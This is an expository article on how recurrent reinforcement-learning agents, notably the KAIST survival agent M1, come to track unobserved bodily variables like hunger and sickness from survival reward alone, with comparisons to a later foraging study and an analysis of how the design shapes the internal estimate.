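# Recurrent networks that learn to track unobserved variables such as hunger from reward alone

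## Acting on what cannot be seen: the background

An animal that finds food has to decide whether to eat it. Eating is risky, because the food may be rotten or a predator may turn up in the meantime, so the choice depends on how hungry the animal is. Suppose the animal cannot sense its hunger, and nothing in view shows how long it can last without a meal. It has only its memory of what it met and what it did, perhaps a meal some time ago and then a long run from a predator. It could still use that memory to estimate how hungry it must be, much as a driver with a broken fuel gauge counts the miles since the last fill-up.

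The same problem arises for artificial neural networks that learn by trial and error. A designer can simulate such an animal, withhold its hunger from the network that controls it, and reward the network only for survival. The question is whether the network will still develop an internal number that rises and falls with the animal's hunger. Cho, Lee and Yoon (2021), at the Korean university KAIST, built a test of this in *Inducing Functions through Reinforcement Learning without Task Specification*. The question draws on two bodies of theory, one about learning from reward and one about acting on incomplete information.

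### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker, called the agent, by letting it interact with an environment. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In supervised learning, the simulated animal would be given the right action for every example, such as running instead of eating. Here it learns only from the reward, which in the simplest survival task is 1 for every step it survives. The animal's body counts as part of the environment, because the network can change the animal's hunger by making it eat or run but cannot observe that hunger directly.

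An episode is one life of the agent, from its first step to its death. A rollout is one run of the agent in its environment from start to end, which researchers record for training or testing. For an agent of this kind, each rollout is one episode. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment onwards. With a reward of 1 per step, the return at the start of an episode is the number of steps the agent lives.

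Most algorithms count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a power of a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Murphy's (2024) survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of $\gamma = 0.99$, at which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite even when a run never ends. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, also interpret the discounted sum as the expected total reward when the run has probability $1-\gamma$ of stopping at each step, which suits an animal that can die. With a factor of 0.99, the risk of stopping is one per cent per step, and an agent that earns 1 per step can expect about 100 in total.

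A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "run from predators, eat whatever looks edible". An agent can find a good policy by learning Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward, discounted as above, that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. If the Q-values in front of a piece of food are 31 for eating, 28 for staying put and 25 for running, the agent should eat.

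Nobody hands the agent these numbers. It starts with arbitrary guesses and corrects them after every step. If action $a$ in state $s$ brought reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the correction is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The bracket holds the gap between two guesses about the same future. The older guess is $Q(s,a)$. The newer one has the advantage of a step's experience: it consists of the reward that actually came plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Murphy follows the rule through a row of three cells, with a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 1$ and every guess at zero to begin with. The first episode teaches the agent only that the last move is worth 1. In the second episode the move before it rises to 0.9, because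 it leads to a cell whose best action is now worth 1. The third episode brings the first move to 0.81. Value seeps backwards from the reward to the actions that led up to it, and in the same manner a meal can earn credit for steps of life that come much later.

A table of Q-values works for three cells. When the input is an image, a neural network replaces the table, and each correction adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, to reduce the squared difference between the two guesses. For these corrections, the training program usually samples repeatedly from a store of past experience called a replay buffer.

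An agent that always took the action with the highest current Q-value would never learn how good the others are. An animal whose early guesses favoured running might never eat, and so never learn that eating prolongs its life. A common remedy is the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, under which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. With three actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it takes the highest-valued action about 93 per cent of the time and each of the others about 3 per cent. Designers often lower $\epsilon$ as training goes on.

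### When the present view is not enough

The update above assumes that the state $s$ is known. In this theory, a state contains everything about the present that affects the future, so once the state and the action are fixed, earlier events make no difference to what comes next. For the animal, the state must include both its hunger and the object in front of it, but the animal sees only the object.

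An environment is partially observable if the current observation does not reveal its full state. Such an environment is formally modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP specifies the possible states, actions and observations, the probability of each starting state, the reward, and the discount factor. It also includes a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$, and an observation rule $O(o \mid s)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ in state $s$.

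Kaelbling and colleagues consider a robot in an office building full of similar corridors. If its policy uses only the latest observation, the robot does the same thing in every place that looks the same, even where it should act differently. Some randomness in its actions helps a little, because the robot will then sometimes do the right thing and is less likely to get stuck in a loop. Similarly, an animal that reacts only to the sight of food must treat food the same way whether it has just eaten or is about to starve.

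To do better, the agent has to use its history, that is, everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. The history, written $h$, begins with the first observation, then lists each action followed by the observation that came after it, up to the present step. In a partially observable environment, policies and Q-values are functions of the history, and $Q(h,a)$ takes the place of $Q(s,a)$ in the update.

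Even a complete record of the history may not reveal everything about the current state. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the game Battleship, in which a player fires at the squares of a grid to sink ships it cannot see. In the hardest version, the player learns only whether the last shot hit, and must remember where it has already fired. An easier version displays all earlier hits and misses, and the easiest shows the ships themselves. With a good memory, a player of the hardest version can do as well as one who sees all earlier hits and misses, but generally not as well as one who sees the ships, because the history does not contain the positions of ships that have not been hit.

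The history also grows with every step, which makes it hard to feed to a network with an input of fixed size. The simplest solution is to keep only the last few observations. This often works in video games, where a single frame shows where the ball is and a few frames in a row show where it is heading. It works less well for hunger. With a window of four steps, an animal that ate five steps ago looks the same as one that ate fifty steps ago. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, also read a window of past inputs, though usually a far longer one.

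### Networks that carry a state forward

A recurrent network deals with the growing history differently. It keeps a list of numbers, its recurrent state, and revises that list at every step. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set out the scheme for an agent that learns Q-values. In slightly different letters it reads

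$$z_t = u(z_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad x_t = (a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The new state $z_t$ is a function of the previous state $z_{t-1}$, the last action and the latest observation $o_t$. A second function turns $z_t$ into one Q-value per action. A network without recurrence computes its Q-values from $o_t$ alone, so the same observation always produces the same Q-values.

A function $u$ that tracks the animal's hunger is easy to write by hand. It stores a single number $z$, which it sets to zero after a meal and otherwise increases by a small amount, or by a larger amount after a run. Storing $z$ takes no more memory after a thousand steps than after ten. A trained network learns $u$ instead. The weights of $u$ are the same at every step, and training has to find values for them that raise the return.

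Recurrent networks are trained by backpropagation through time, which traces an error in a Q-value back through the chain of recurrent states to the earlier inputs that contributed to it. A wrong prediction at step 30 can thus change how the network registers a meal at step 12. Long chains make training difficult, so many agents use recurrent units with gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state is kept at each update. These units are usually long short-term memory (LSTM) or gated recurrent units (GRU). Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, joined an LSTM to a deep Q-network, a combination since known as deep recurrent Q-learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) identifies two drawbacks of recurrence: the network must process a sequence one step at a time, and everything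 it retains has to fit into a state of fixed size.

### What the history supports: beliefs

An agent's belief is the probability distribution over the environment's states given the history. It describes exactly what the agent could know about the unobserved part of its environment. An animal's belief might assign a probability of 70 per cent to moderate hunger, 25 per cent to severe hunger and 5 per cent to no hunger.

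Keeping only a single best guess is simpler, but it discards uncertainty that can affect the decision. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of an office robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. The robot should perhaps read a sign on the wall, which would waste time if it already knew its floor.

The belief does not have to be computed afresh from the whole history at each step. Bayes' rule turns the old belief into the new one in two moves. First the agent works out where its action may have led: each state it considered possible passes its probability on to the states that could follow. Then it takes account of what it now observes, multiplying the probability of each state by the chance of that observation in that state, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For an old belief $b$, an action $a$ and a new observation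 $o'$,

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'') \sum_{s} T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

Kaelbling and colleagues try this out on a row of four cells with a goal in the third. The agent can tell only whether it is on the goal. Its moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise take it in the opposite direction, and it stays in place if it moves into the wall at either end. It is equally likely to start in cell 1, 2 or 4. After it moves east, the probabilities for the four cells are about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. It does not see the goal, which rules out cell 3, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is in cell 4 rises to 0.74.

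An animal can make the same kind of inference about its hunger, because being alive is evidence. Suppose severe hunger kills with probability 0.2 per step, mild hunger never kills, and the animal considers the two equally likely. If it is still alive a step later and its hunger has not changed, the probability of severe hunger drops from 0.5 to about 0.44. The inference is easier if the animal knows its initial hunger and every event changes it by a fixed, known amount. Its belief then assigns all probability to one value, which it can update with simple arithmetic.

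*Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same formula to language-model agents rather than robots or animals. For these agents, an observation may be a snippet from a retrieved document, and the unobserved state is the true state of the task.

To use the formula, an agent needs the rules $T$ and $O$, and a network that learns from reward alone starts with neither. Even with both, the exact computation is unmanageable in large environments; Murphy calls it "wildly intractable". But the network's update has the same form as the belief update, since both compute a new summary from the old one, the last action and the latest observation. This similarity, together with a 1965 result that the belief is enough for acting well, underlies the view that the recurrent state tracks a belief. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van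 Gerven, 2026) describes this view as the standard reading of recurrent agents.

### Two things with the name "hidden"

The literature uses "hidden" to describe both variables in the environment and the internal state of the network. Cho and colleagues call hunger and sickness "hidden variables", treating them as part of the environment. Lambrechts and colleagues use "hidden states" for the numbers inside the network. Murphy uses "hidden state" for both and gives them the same letter.

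Hunger and the numbers in a recurrent network are hidden in different senses. Hunger is hidden from the agent, but the experimenter, who runs the simulation, can read it at any step. The network's numbers are hidden only in that they are neither its input nor its final output. The experimenter can read those too, and so can compare them with hunger.

An unobserved variable is a quantity in the environment that affects what happens but is missing from the agent's current input; some authors call it latent. The recurrent state is the set of numbers that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses "memory" only for the recurrent state, not for stores of past episodes. One such store is the replay buffer, which the training program uses but the agent does not consult when it chooses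 an action.

At every step after the first, the recurrent part of the KAIST agent outputs two numbers, which the rest of the network uses to compute Q-values. We call these two numbers the estimate. The experimenters compare them with hunger or sickness only after training.

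## The survival experiment: an agent that tracks hunger and sickness

Cho and colleagues posted their experiment in November 2021 and presented a later version at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop on deep reinforcement learning. At each step, their simulated animal faces one object and either stays, runs or eats. Its only reward is 1 for every step it survives. Two variables, hunger and sickness, describe its body, and the animal dies if either gets high enough.

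The objects fall into four classes, including prey and predators. The experimenters assign a digit to each class, and the agent sees a handwritten example of that digit instead of the class name. The examples come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Because handwriting varies, the agent meets each class in many different forms. To act sensibly, it must identify the object from the picture and also work out the condition of its own body, which the picture doesn't show.

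### The rules of the environment

Hunger and sickness change by fixed amounts that depend on what the animal does. Staying adds 0.05 to hunger and subtracts 0.05 from sickness. Running adds 0.15 to hunger and 0.10 to sickness. Eating prey adds 0.05 to sickness and reduces hunger to 0, at least from the moderate level in the episode worked through below.

Neither hunger nor sickness carries any risk of death up to 0.7, but death is certain if either reaches 1.0. Predators can also kill the agent. The code that Cho and colleagues released logs deaths under three labels ending in p, h and s, which evidently stand for predator, hunger and sickness.

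Under these rules, an animal that runs from everything escapes its predators but quickly gets hungry. Five runs in a row raise its hunger from zero to 0.75, past the safe limit, while a resting animal takes 15 steps to get that hungry. Running also makes the animal sick. Recovering from a single run takes two steps of rest, which add another 0.10 to its hunger, so it can't rest indefinitely and must eventually eat.

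The same figures determine how often the animal has to eat. Suppose it starts at a hunger of 0.30, never runs, and can always find prey. If each meal brings its hunger to 0, it can stay for eight steps before its hunger reaches 0.70, eat at the ninth, stay for fourteen more, eat at the twenty-fourth, and so on. It needs three well-spaced meals to live 40 steps without entering the dangerous range. Without eating, it would reach a hunger of 1.0 after 14 steps and die.

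### One episode by hand

Suppose the animal starts with hunger at 0.30 and sickness at 0.20, and then stays, runs, eats prey, stays twice, runs and stays again.

| Step | Action | Hunger afterwards | Sickness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | Stay | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 2 | Run | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Eat prey | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Stay | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Stay | 0.10 | 0.20 |
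| 6 | Run | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 7 | Stay | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Hunger and sickness both stay well below 0.7 during these seven steps, so neither puts the animal at risk. But the number of times it could safely run changes. After step 2, hunger is at 0.50, and two more runs would raise it to 0.80. After step 4, hunger is at 0.05, and four runs would raise it only to 0.65. The animal could see the same picture of a digit at both moments.

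An observer who saw only the actions and the objects could fill in the last two columns, given the starting values. There is even a shortcut. Current hunger depends only on what has happened since the last meal that brought it to 0. If the animal has since stayed $n_{\text{stay}}$ times and run $n_{\text{run}}$ times, then

$$\text{hunger} = 0.05\,n_{\text{stay}} + 0.15\,n_{\text{run}}$$

After step 7, the agent has stayed three times and run once since the meal, which gives 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, as in the table. The starting value, also 0.30, no longer affects the result, so the match is a coincidence.

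Sickness behaves differently. No event in this episode returns it to a fixed value, so the observer has to count from the beginning:

$$\text{sickness} = \text{starting value} - 0.05\,N_{\text{stay}} + 0.10\,N_{\text{run}} + 0.05\,N_{\text{prey}}$$

where the capital letters count events over the whole episode. With four stays, two runs and one meal, the result is 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. An observer who had the starting value wrong by 0.10 would still be wrong by 0.10 at step 7, as long as sickness never ran into its lower limit. For hunger, the same mistake would have vanished at step 3.

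Hunger and sickness are both sums that are easy to compute. When a network learns to approximate them, its estimate of hunger resets whenever the animal eats its fill, but its errors on sickness can persist and accumulate.

### The agent M1

Cho and colleagues call their main agent M1. It has three parts, which they train together.

The first part is a convolutional network, the usual type for images, which turns the picture into four numbers. The second part is recurrent and produces the estimate, two numbers limited to the range 0 to 1. The third is a small network of ordinary layers that combines the outputs of the other two into one Q-value for each of the three actions.

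Step 3 of the episode shows how the parts would work together in an agent that had learned its task well. The picture shows the digit for prey, and the image network turns it into a pattern of four numbers that the final network treats as food. The recurrent part's estimate is about 0.50 for hunger and 0.25 for sickness. The final network computes a higher Q-value for eating than for staying or running, so the agent eats. The recurrent part should then lower its hunger estimate to about 0 and raise its sickness estimate to about 0.30. This update depends on the object as well as the action, because eating has this effect only when the object is prey. Misreading the digit would therefore spoil both the choice of action and the updated estimate.

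The agent receives the true hunger and sickness at the first step. After that, it has only the pictures and its own actions to go by. In the workshop abstract by Cho and colleagues, the initial value is given "at each time step", but in the 2021 text it is given only at the first.

The design also fixes how many numbers the estimate contains and their range, both of which match the two variables of the animal's body. But it leaves open how those numbers should change when the animal stays, runs or eats. The weights of the recurrent part determine this, and they start out arbitrary.

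### How training reaches the estimate

M1 learns Q-values by the method described earlier, in which the agent corrects an older guess towards a newer one. Write $c_t$ for the four numbers from the image and $e_t$ for the two numbers of the estimate. Training then reduces the squared error

$$L = \bigl(\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(c_{t+1}, e_{t+1}, a') - Q(c_t, e_t, a_t)\,\bigr)^2$$

The hat marks a target network, an older copy of the agent that supplies the newer guess. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* explains that if a network generates the targets it is learning to match, each correction also moves the target, and learning can oscillate or diverge. Deep Q-learning therefore keeps the copy fixed for 10,000 updates at a time.

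The error doesn't include true hunger or true sickness, but it can still change the estimate $e_t$ because the Q-value depends on it. Suppose the final network has learned to lower the Q-value of staying by 20 for each unit increase in the first number of $e_t$. If the Q-value is 18 and the target is 15, the prediction is too high by 3, and a slightly higher first number would have reduced the error. Backpropagation therefore adjusts the recurrent part's weights so that a similar history will produce a higher number next time. It also adjusts the final network, because the 20 may have been wrong. Over many such corrections, the two parts settle into weights that work together, with the recurrent part producing the numbers and the final network using them.

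Each estimate builds on the one from the step before, so it matters how the training program divides past experience. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning* describes two methods. A sequential update runs through an episode from beginning to end, carrying the recurrent state along. A random update starts at an arbitrary point in an episode, sets the recurrent state to zero and covers only a limited number of steps. Random updates fit better with the usual practice in deep Q-learning, which draws scattered experiences so that consecutive corrections do not all come from the same situation. But a network that always starts from zero has trouble learning anything that spans more steps than the stretch it trains on.

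Hausknecht and Stone found that the two kinds of update performed about equally well on Atari games, and they used random updates throughout. Those games require little memory. They could not identify any game among the 49 in an earlier Atari benchmark that remained partially observable once the player could see the last four frames.

The distant past matters far more in the survival environment. If the network sees only a random stretch of eight steps in which the animal stays, it can tell that hunger rose by 0.40, but not whether it rose from 0.05 to 0.45, which is safe, or from 0.50 to 0.90, which is close to death. If the stretch includes a filling meal, the network can work out hunger from that point on. No comparable event reveals the level of sickness, so it remains uncertain even if the network adds up every change correctly.

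One remedy is to store the recurrent state along with the experience and resume from it later. Kapturowski, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, examined the problems this can cause. The network's weights keep changing after the agent stores its experience, so the stored state comes from an outdated version of the network and may no longer represent the same thing in the current one. The training strategy developed in this work produced the first agent to exceed human-level performance in 52 of 57 Atari games.

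Cho and colleagues propose a sequential update for M1 and compare it with Kapturowski's. The program runs the recurrent part through a sub-episode, which is a fixed number of consecutive steps, and computes the estimates in order. They set the length to 60 steps in their instructions for training M1, and also released a model trained with 20. For the alternative, which draws its experience at random, they set the length to 8.

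These lengths mean something different here than in Atari because a well-informed agent lives for about 40 steps. A sub-episode of 60 steps can hold an entire typical life, one of 20 holds half of it, and one of 8 holds a fifth. If the recurrent part added 0.04 to hunger for each step of rest, instead of 0.05, it would be off by only 0.08 after eight steps. After fourteen steps from zero, it would put hunger at 0.56 when the true value was 0.70, the edge of the dangerous range. The longer the sub-episode, the more these small errors add up and affect survival, and the stronger the training signal to correct them. However, each correction also has to travel through a longer chain of recurrent states.

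### Survival with and without the missing information

Cho and colleagues trained two other agents to compare with M1. Without them, M1's return would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows in advance how long an animal can survive among these predators.

B1 receives the true hunger and sickness at every step, so it doesn't need to estimate them, and it reaches a return of about 40. B2 receives neither and stays under 20. The same program trains both agents, with a single setting that determines whether the agent receives these variables. Knowing hunger and sickness therefore adds more than 20 steps of life, over half of B1's return.

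The experiment depends on this gap. If B2 had lived as long as B1, the animal's condition would have been irrelevant to its choices, and an agent trained only to survive would have had no use for an estimate of it. B2's survival time is also short in absolute terms. Under the rules above, an animal that started at a hunger of 0.30 and only rested would last 14 steps if no predator caught it.

M1 performs nearly as well as B1, so for staying alive, its estimate is nearly as good as the true values. The comparison with B2 is slightly less clean because B2 also lacks the starting values that M1 receives. Part of the gap between M1 and B2 may reflect the benefit of knowing those values early in life, before there is much to track.

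M1 could earn a good return without the two numbers tracking hunger and sickness. It might have used its history in some other way, such as eating whenever it had not eaten for ten steps. So Cho and colleagues ran the trained agent through 200 test rollouts and compared the estimate with the true variables. The correlation was 0.9772 for hunger and 0.9450 for sickness, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Both figures come from one assignment of digits to object classes. How strong this evidence is depends on how the variables change over an episode, which the section on measurement discusses.

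The correlation is slightly higher for hunger than for sickness, as the rules suggest it should be. A filling meal gives the network a chance to correct accumulated error in its estimate of hunger, and sickness has no equivalent. This is only a possible explanation, because the difference is small and might change with a different assignment of digits.

At the same time, the image network learned to distinguish the classes of object with its four outputs, although the agent received no labels for the pictures. Cho and colleagues count this as a second function that the agent acquired from reward. The two functions depend on each other, since the agent cannot track its hunger well without recognising what it has eaten.

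### What Cho and colleagues make of it

Cho and colleagues present the work as inspired by biology. They argue that animals developed the ability to recognise objects without specific training, because it made them fitter for their environment. An artificial agent might acquire such abilities in the same way if its designers put it in a suitable environment and rewarded it only for surviving. On their account, image classification and the estimation of unobserved variables were "naturally and simultaneously induced", with no pre-training and no specification of either task.

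The analogy is loose in that evolution works on populations over many generations, while M1 is a single network whose weights change by backpropagation. But both involve the same kind of feedback. Survival depends on how well the whole animal did, and doesn't show which of its abilities was at fault when it did badly.

Cho and colleagues built their custom environment so that recognising digits and keeping track of the body would be useful, describing it as one "where developing certain functions may facilitate decision making". The experiment therefore shows that reward for survival can be enough to produce these functions when they are useful and the network has suitable parts. It gives little indication of how often this would happen in an environment not designed for the purpose, or whether a network without a two-number output would form anything as easy to read.

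### The nearest later experiment

In the five years since the KAIST experiment, nobody appears to have published a replication or a study that builds directly on it. Cho and colleagues released their trained models and their code, most of which comes from an existing library called rlkit, so anyone could easily rerun the experiment with other digits or without the starting values.

The closest independent result comes from research on animal vision. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) had an agent forage in a three-dimensional field rendered by the *Doom* game engine. The agent's satiety, the inverse of hunger, runs from 0 to 100 and falls at a constant rate, and the agent dies when it reaches 0. The field contains ten classes of object. Five are poisonous and subtract 5 to 25 points of satiety, and five are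 nourishing and add 10 to 50, up to the maximum of 100. An agent that does nothing lives for 200 simulation frames.

Sokoloski and colleagues independently varied whether the agent had a recurrent network and whether it received its current satiety as an input. A network with neither memory nor the satiety signal resembles B2 among the KAIST agents, and one that receives the signal resembles B1. A recurrent network without the signal resembles M1, except that M1 also receives a starting value.

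To find out what the agents had learned, Sokoloski and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames and tested how well satiety predicted each agent's value estimate, a single number for the total reward the agent expects from its present situation. Satiety did not predict this number at all for agents with neither memory nor the signal, but predicted it very well for agents that received the signal. Satiety was also predictive for the recurrent agents without the signal, and they conclude that memory allowed these agents to estimate their own satiety.

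This experiment supports the KAIST result in a much richer environment, with a different learning algorithm and no output reserved for tracking hunger. But it is weaker evidence in two ways. First, it relates satiety to the agent's expected reward, whereas Cho and colleagues compared hunger directly with a number inside the network. Second, expected reward could track satiety partly because of other things that correlate with it, such as how much food is nearby.

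The second weakness lies in the reward, which at every frame equals the agent's current satiety. Suppose satiety stands at $s$ and falls by $c$ per frame, and the agent finds nothing to eat. Leaving death aside, its discounted future reward is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k (s - ck) = \frac{s}{1-\gamma} - \frac{c\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The first term is satiety times a constant, so an agent that learns to predict its reward is learning to predict a quantity that depends partly on satiety, even though satiety is not among its inputs. M1 lacks this guidance because its reward is 1 whether hunger is 0.10 or 0.90. Hunger affects M1's rewards only by changing how soon they stop.

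The two experiments also differ in how well memory makes up for the missing signal. M1 lived nearly as long as B1, but in the foraging task, recurrent agents with the satiety signal outlived those without it on every version of the task. One reason may be that agents in the foraging task can infer less about their bodies from their history. In the simplest version, all nourishing objects look like the same red apple, though one may add 10 points and another 50. An agent cannot tell by sight how much an apple added, and more memory would not help. In the KAIST environment, by contrast, the object and the action together determine how much each variable changes.

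But the recurrent agents without the signal did not make full use of the information they carried about their satiety. Food that would take satiety above 100 is partly wasted, and agents with the signal often stopped in front of food while their satiety was high, then ate it later. The recurrent agents without it did not do this, and they wasted even more food than agents with no memory, whose expected reward predicted satiety no better than chance. Sokoloski and colleagues found this surprising, given what the recurrent agents had learned to track.

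## What "unobserved" and "unsupervised" mean here

The KAIST agent and the recurrent foragers both track a condition of the body that their current input leaves out. One could say that they learn an unobserved variable without supervision, but that phrase can stand for four different claims:

- The variable is missing from the agent's current input.
- The variable is missing from the agent's whole history, so that even a perfect memory would not reveal it.
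- The variable is never a training target, which means that training never compares an output of the network with the variable's true value.
- Nothing in the agent's design favours representing the variable.

Two of these claims hold for M1, the main KAIST agent. Hunger and sickness are never training targets, and they are missing from the input after the first step. The other two claims fail because M1's history determines both variables exactly, and its design strongly favours a match between its two outputs and the two variables.

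### Missing from the input, present in the history

Some agents that sound similar to M1 don't meet even the basic requirement that the variable be missing from the current input. Hayes (2026), in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, trained agents to forage on a 7 by 7 grid while their energy ran down. Hayes then fitted probes, which are small models that read a variable out of a network's internal activity. The probes could still detect low energy when Hayes withheld from them the features that carry energy explicitly. But energy is one of the seven numbers in every observation the agent receives. The network may have passed on the number it had just received, so the result does not show that it could work out its energy from memory. M1 receives no such number after the first step.

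Whether the history reveals a variable depends on the environment, not on the network. *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (Bonet, 2009) studies partially observable environments in which every action has a fixed outcome. In the game Mastermind, for example, a player guesses at a secret word and learns after each guess how many symbols match. All uncertainty in such an environment comes from the starting state, so an agent that knows the starting state can work out every later state.

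The survival environment isn't entirely of this type, because an animal in the dangerous range may or may not die. But hunger and sickness change according to fixed rules, so their values at every step are determined by their starting values, the objects the agent sees and the actions it chooses, all of which are available to the agent. By contrast, the record of a Battleship player's past shots doesn't contain the location of a ship the player hasn't hit yet.

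Apart from recognising the pictures, M1's task is to keep a running total from a known start. Neuroscientists call the spatial version, in which one tracks one's position by adding up one's movements, path integration. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 recurrent networks on it. Each network received a starting position in a square arena 2.2 metres wide and then a sequence of velocities, and had to report its position. Most learned to do this with an error below 10 centimetres. Recurrent networks can evidently learn to keep a running total from a known start, at least when training corrects them on the total itself.

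In the foraging task of Sokoloski and colleagues, how much an agent can infer about its satiety from its history depends on the version. In the version with handwritten digits, each of the ten classes of object has its own digit, so an agent that reads them correctly can tell how much each meal was worth. Another version uses eight striped patterns for the ten classes, and one pattern stands for both food worth 10 points and food worth 20. An agent that eats five of these gains between 50 and 100 points, before any waste, but can't tell exactly how many. In the version where all food looks like the same red apple, the agent can tell even less about how much it has gained. Satiety in these last two versions is unobserved in a stronger sense than hunger is for M1.

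### Never a training target

M1's training never used hunger or sickness as a target, because neither appears in the error that training reduces. The networks of Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, learned from the true position at every step. M1 differs less sharply from the foragers, whose reward at every frame is their satiety.

M1 receives the true values once, as an input. Training doesn't penalise it for failing to reproduce them, and M1 could ignore them if they didn't help it predict its rewards. The way the design uses them still affects what the network learns.

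### What the design contributes

The following argument is an analysis of the design that Cho and colleagues published, not one of their findings.

The recurrent part of M1 outputs two numbers between 0 and 1 and receives them back at the next step. These numbers are M1's only memory, so an animal that has to track two quantities has just enough room for both.

Even so, the numbers needn't be hunger and sickness. Write $h$ for hunger and $s$ for sickness, and suppose the outputs were

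$$u = \frac{h+s}{2}, \qquad v = \frac{1+h-s}{2}$$

With a hunger of 0.50 and a sickness of 0.25, $u$ is 0.375 and $v$ is 0.625. Both original values can be recovered, because $h = u+v-0.5$ and $s = u-v+0.5$. A final network that had learned to use this code could choose the same actions, and the animal would live just as long. But if hunger and sickness varied independently and by equal amounts, the correlation between $u$ and hunger would be only 0.71, far below the 0.98 that Cho and colleagues measured. The survival benefit alone therefore can't explain why each output matches one variable.

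The same ambiguity arises in research on disentangled representations, in which each output of a network corresponds to one of the separate factors behind the data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) proves that no method can guarantee such a representation from data alone, without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that one can scramble the true factors into others that produce the same data with the same probability, so the data can't show which set is real. The remedies it lists are explicit supervision, implicit supervision and built-in preferences. The theorem doesn't strictly cover M1, which also acts and receives rewards, but M1 faces a similar ambiguity because different codes can give the same Q-values. Its design supplies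 two of the three remedies, with the two-number output serving as a built-in preference and the starting values as implicit supervision.

To see how the starting values do this, number the first step 0 and write $e_t$ for the pair of numbers that the final network reads at step $t$. Write $x_t$ for the object and the action at that step, and $f$ for the function that the recurrent part computes. Then

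$$e_0 = (h_0, s_0), \qquad e_{t+1} = f(e_t, x_t)$$

The true values go into both the recurrent part and the final network at step 0, through the same inputs that later carry the estimate. Both parts use the same weights at every step, so they must process a true value and an estimate in the same way.

Suppose the recurrent part stored the two variables in reverse order, sickness first. An animal starts with a hunger of 0.45 and a sickness of 0.10, given with hunger first, and stays. Its hunger becomes 0.50 and its sickness 0.05, so $f$ has to turn (0.45, 0.10) into (0.05, 0.50). Later in some other life, the same pair will be an estimate in reverse order, with sickness at 0.45 and hunger at 0.10. After a stay, $f$ should turn it into (0.40, 0.15). It can't do both, because the input is the same. This conflict doesn't arise if the recurrent part keeps the original order and units.

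This reasoning applies to other codes too. Suppose a perfect agent gives each condition of the body its own code, and the code for condition $b$ equals a possible starting condition $b'$. The recurrent part then gives the same next estimate for both. But staying shifts all conditions by the same amount, so different conditions remain different unless one of them reaches a limit. So $b$ and $b'$ must be the same condition, which means that any code within the range of starting values must equal the true condition.

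The starting values run only from 0 to 0.5. If they covered the whole range from 0 to 1, a perfect agent would have to use the true units everywhere. Instead, it can depart from them in two ways. First, the final network never receives a true value above 0.5, so the agent could store a hunger of 0.80 as 0.70 or 0.90 without causing a conflict. The range above 0.5 includes all the levels at which hunger and sickness can kill. Second, the agent could store all its estimates in the upper half of the scale, for instance hunger as $0.5 + h/2$ and sickness likewise. Both parts would then have to treat numbers below 0.5 as starting values and numbers above it as estimates. Training is unlikely to produce this, because the function is more complicated to learn and doesn't improve survival. A real agent is also imperfect, and its final network receives true values only once in a life of 40 steps,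 so small departures from the true units would do it little harm.

Schaeffer and colleagues give experimental evidence that choices of this kind can determine the form of a network's internal code. They studied grid cells, which are brain cells in mammals that fire when the animal is at any point of a regular triangular lattice. Earlier studies had concluded that networks develop similar units when they learn path integration. Schaeffer and colleagues trained a much larger set of networks and found that most learned to track position but few developed such units. The units never appeared when the networks had to report ordinary x and y coordinates. They depended on a specially shaped output format, which earlier researchers had chosen with grid cells in mind.

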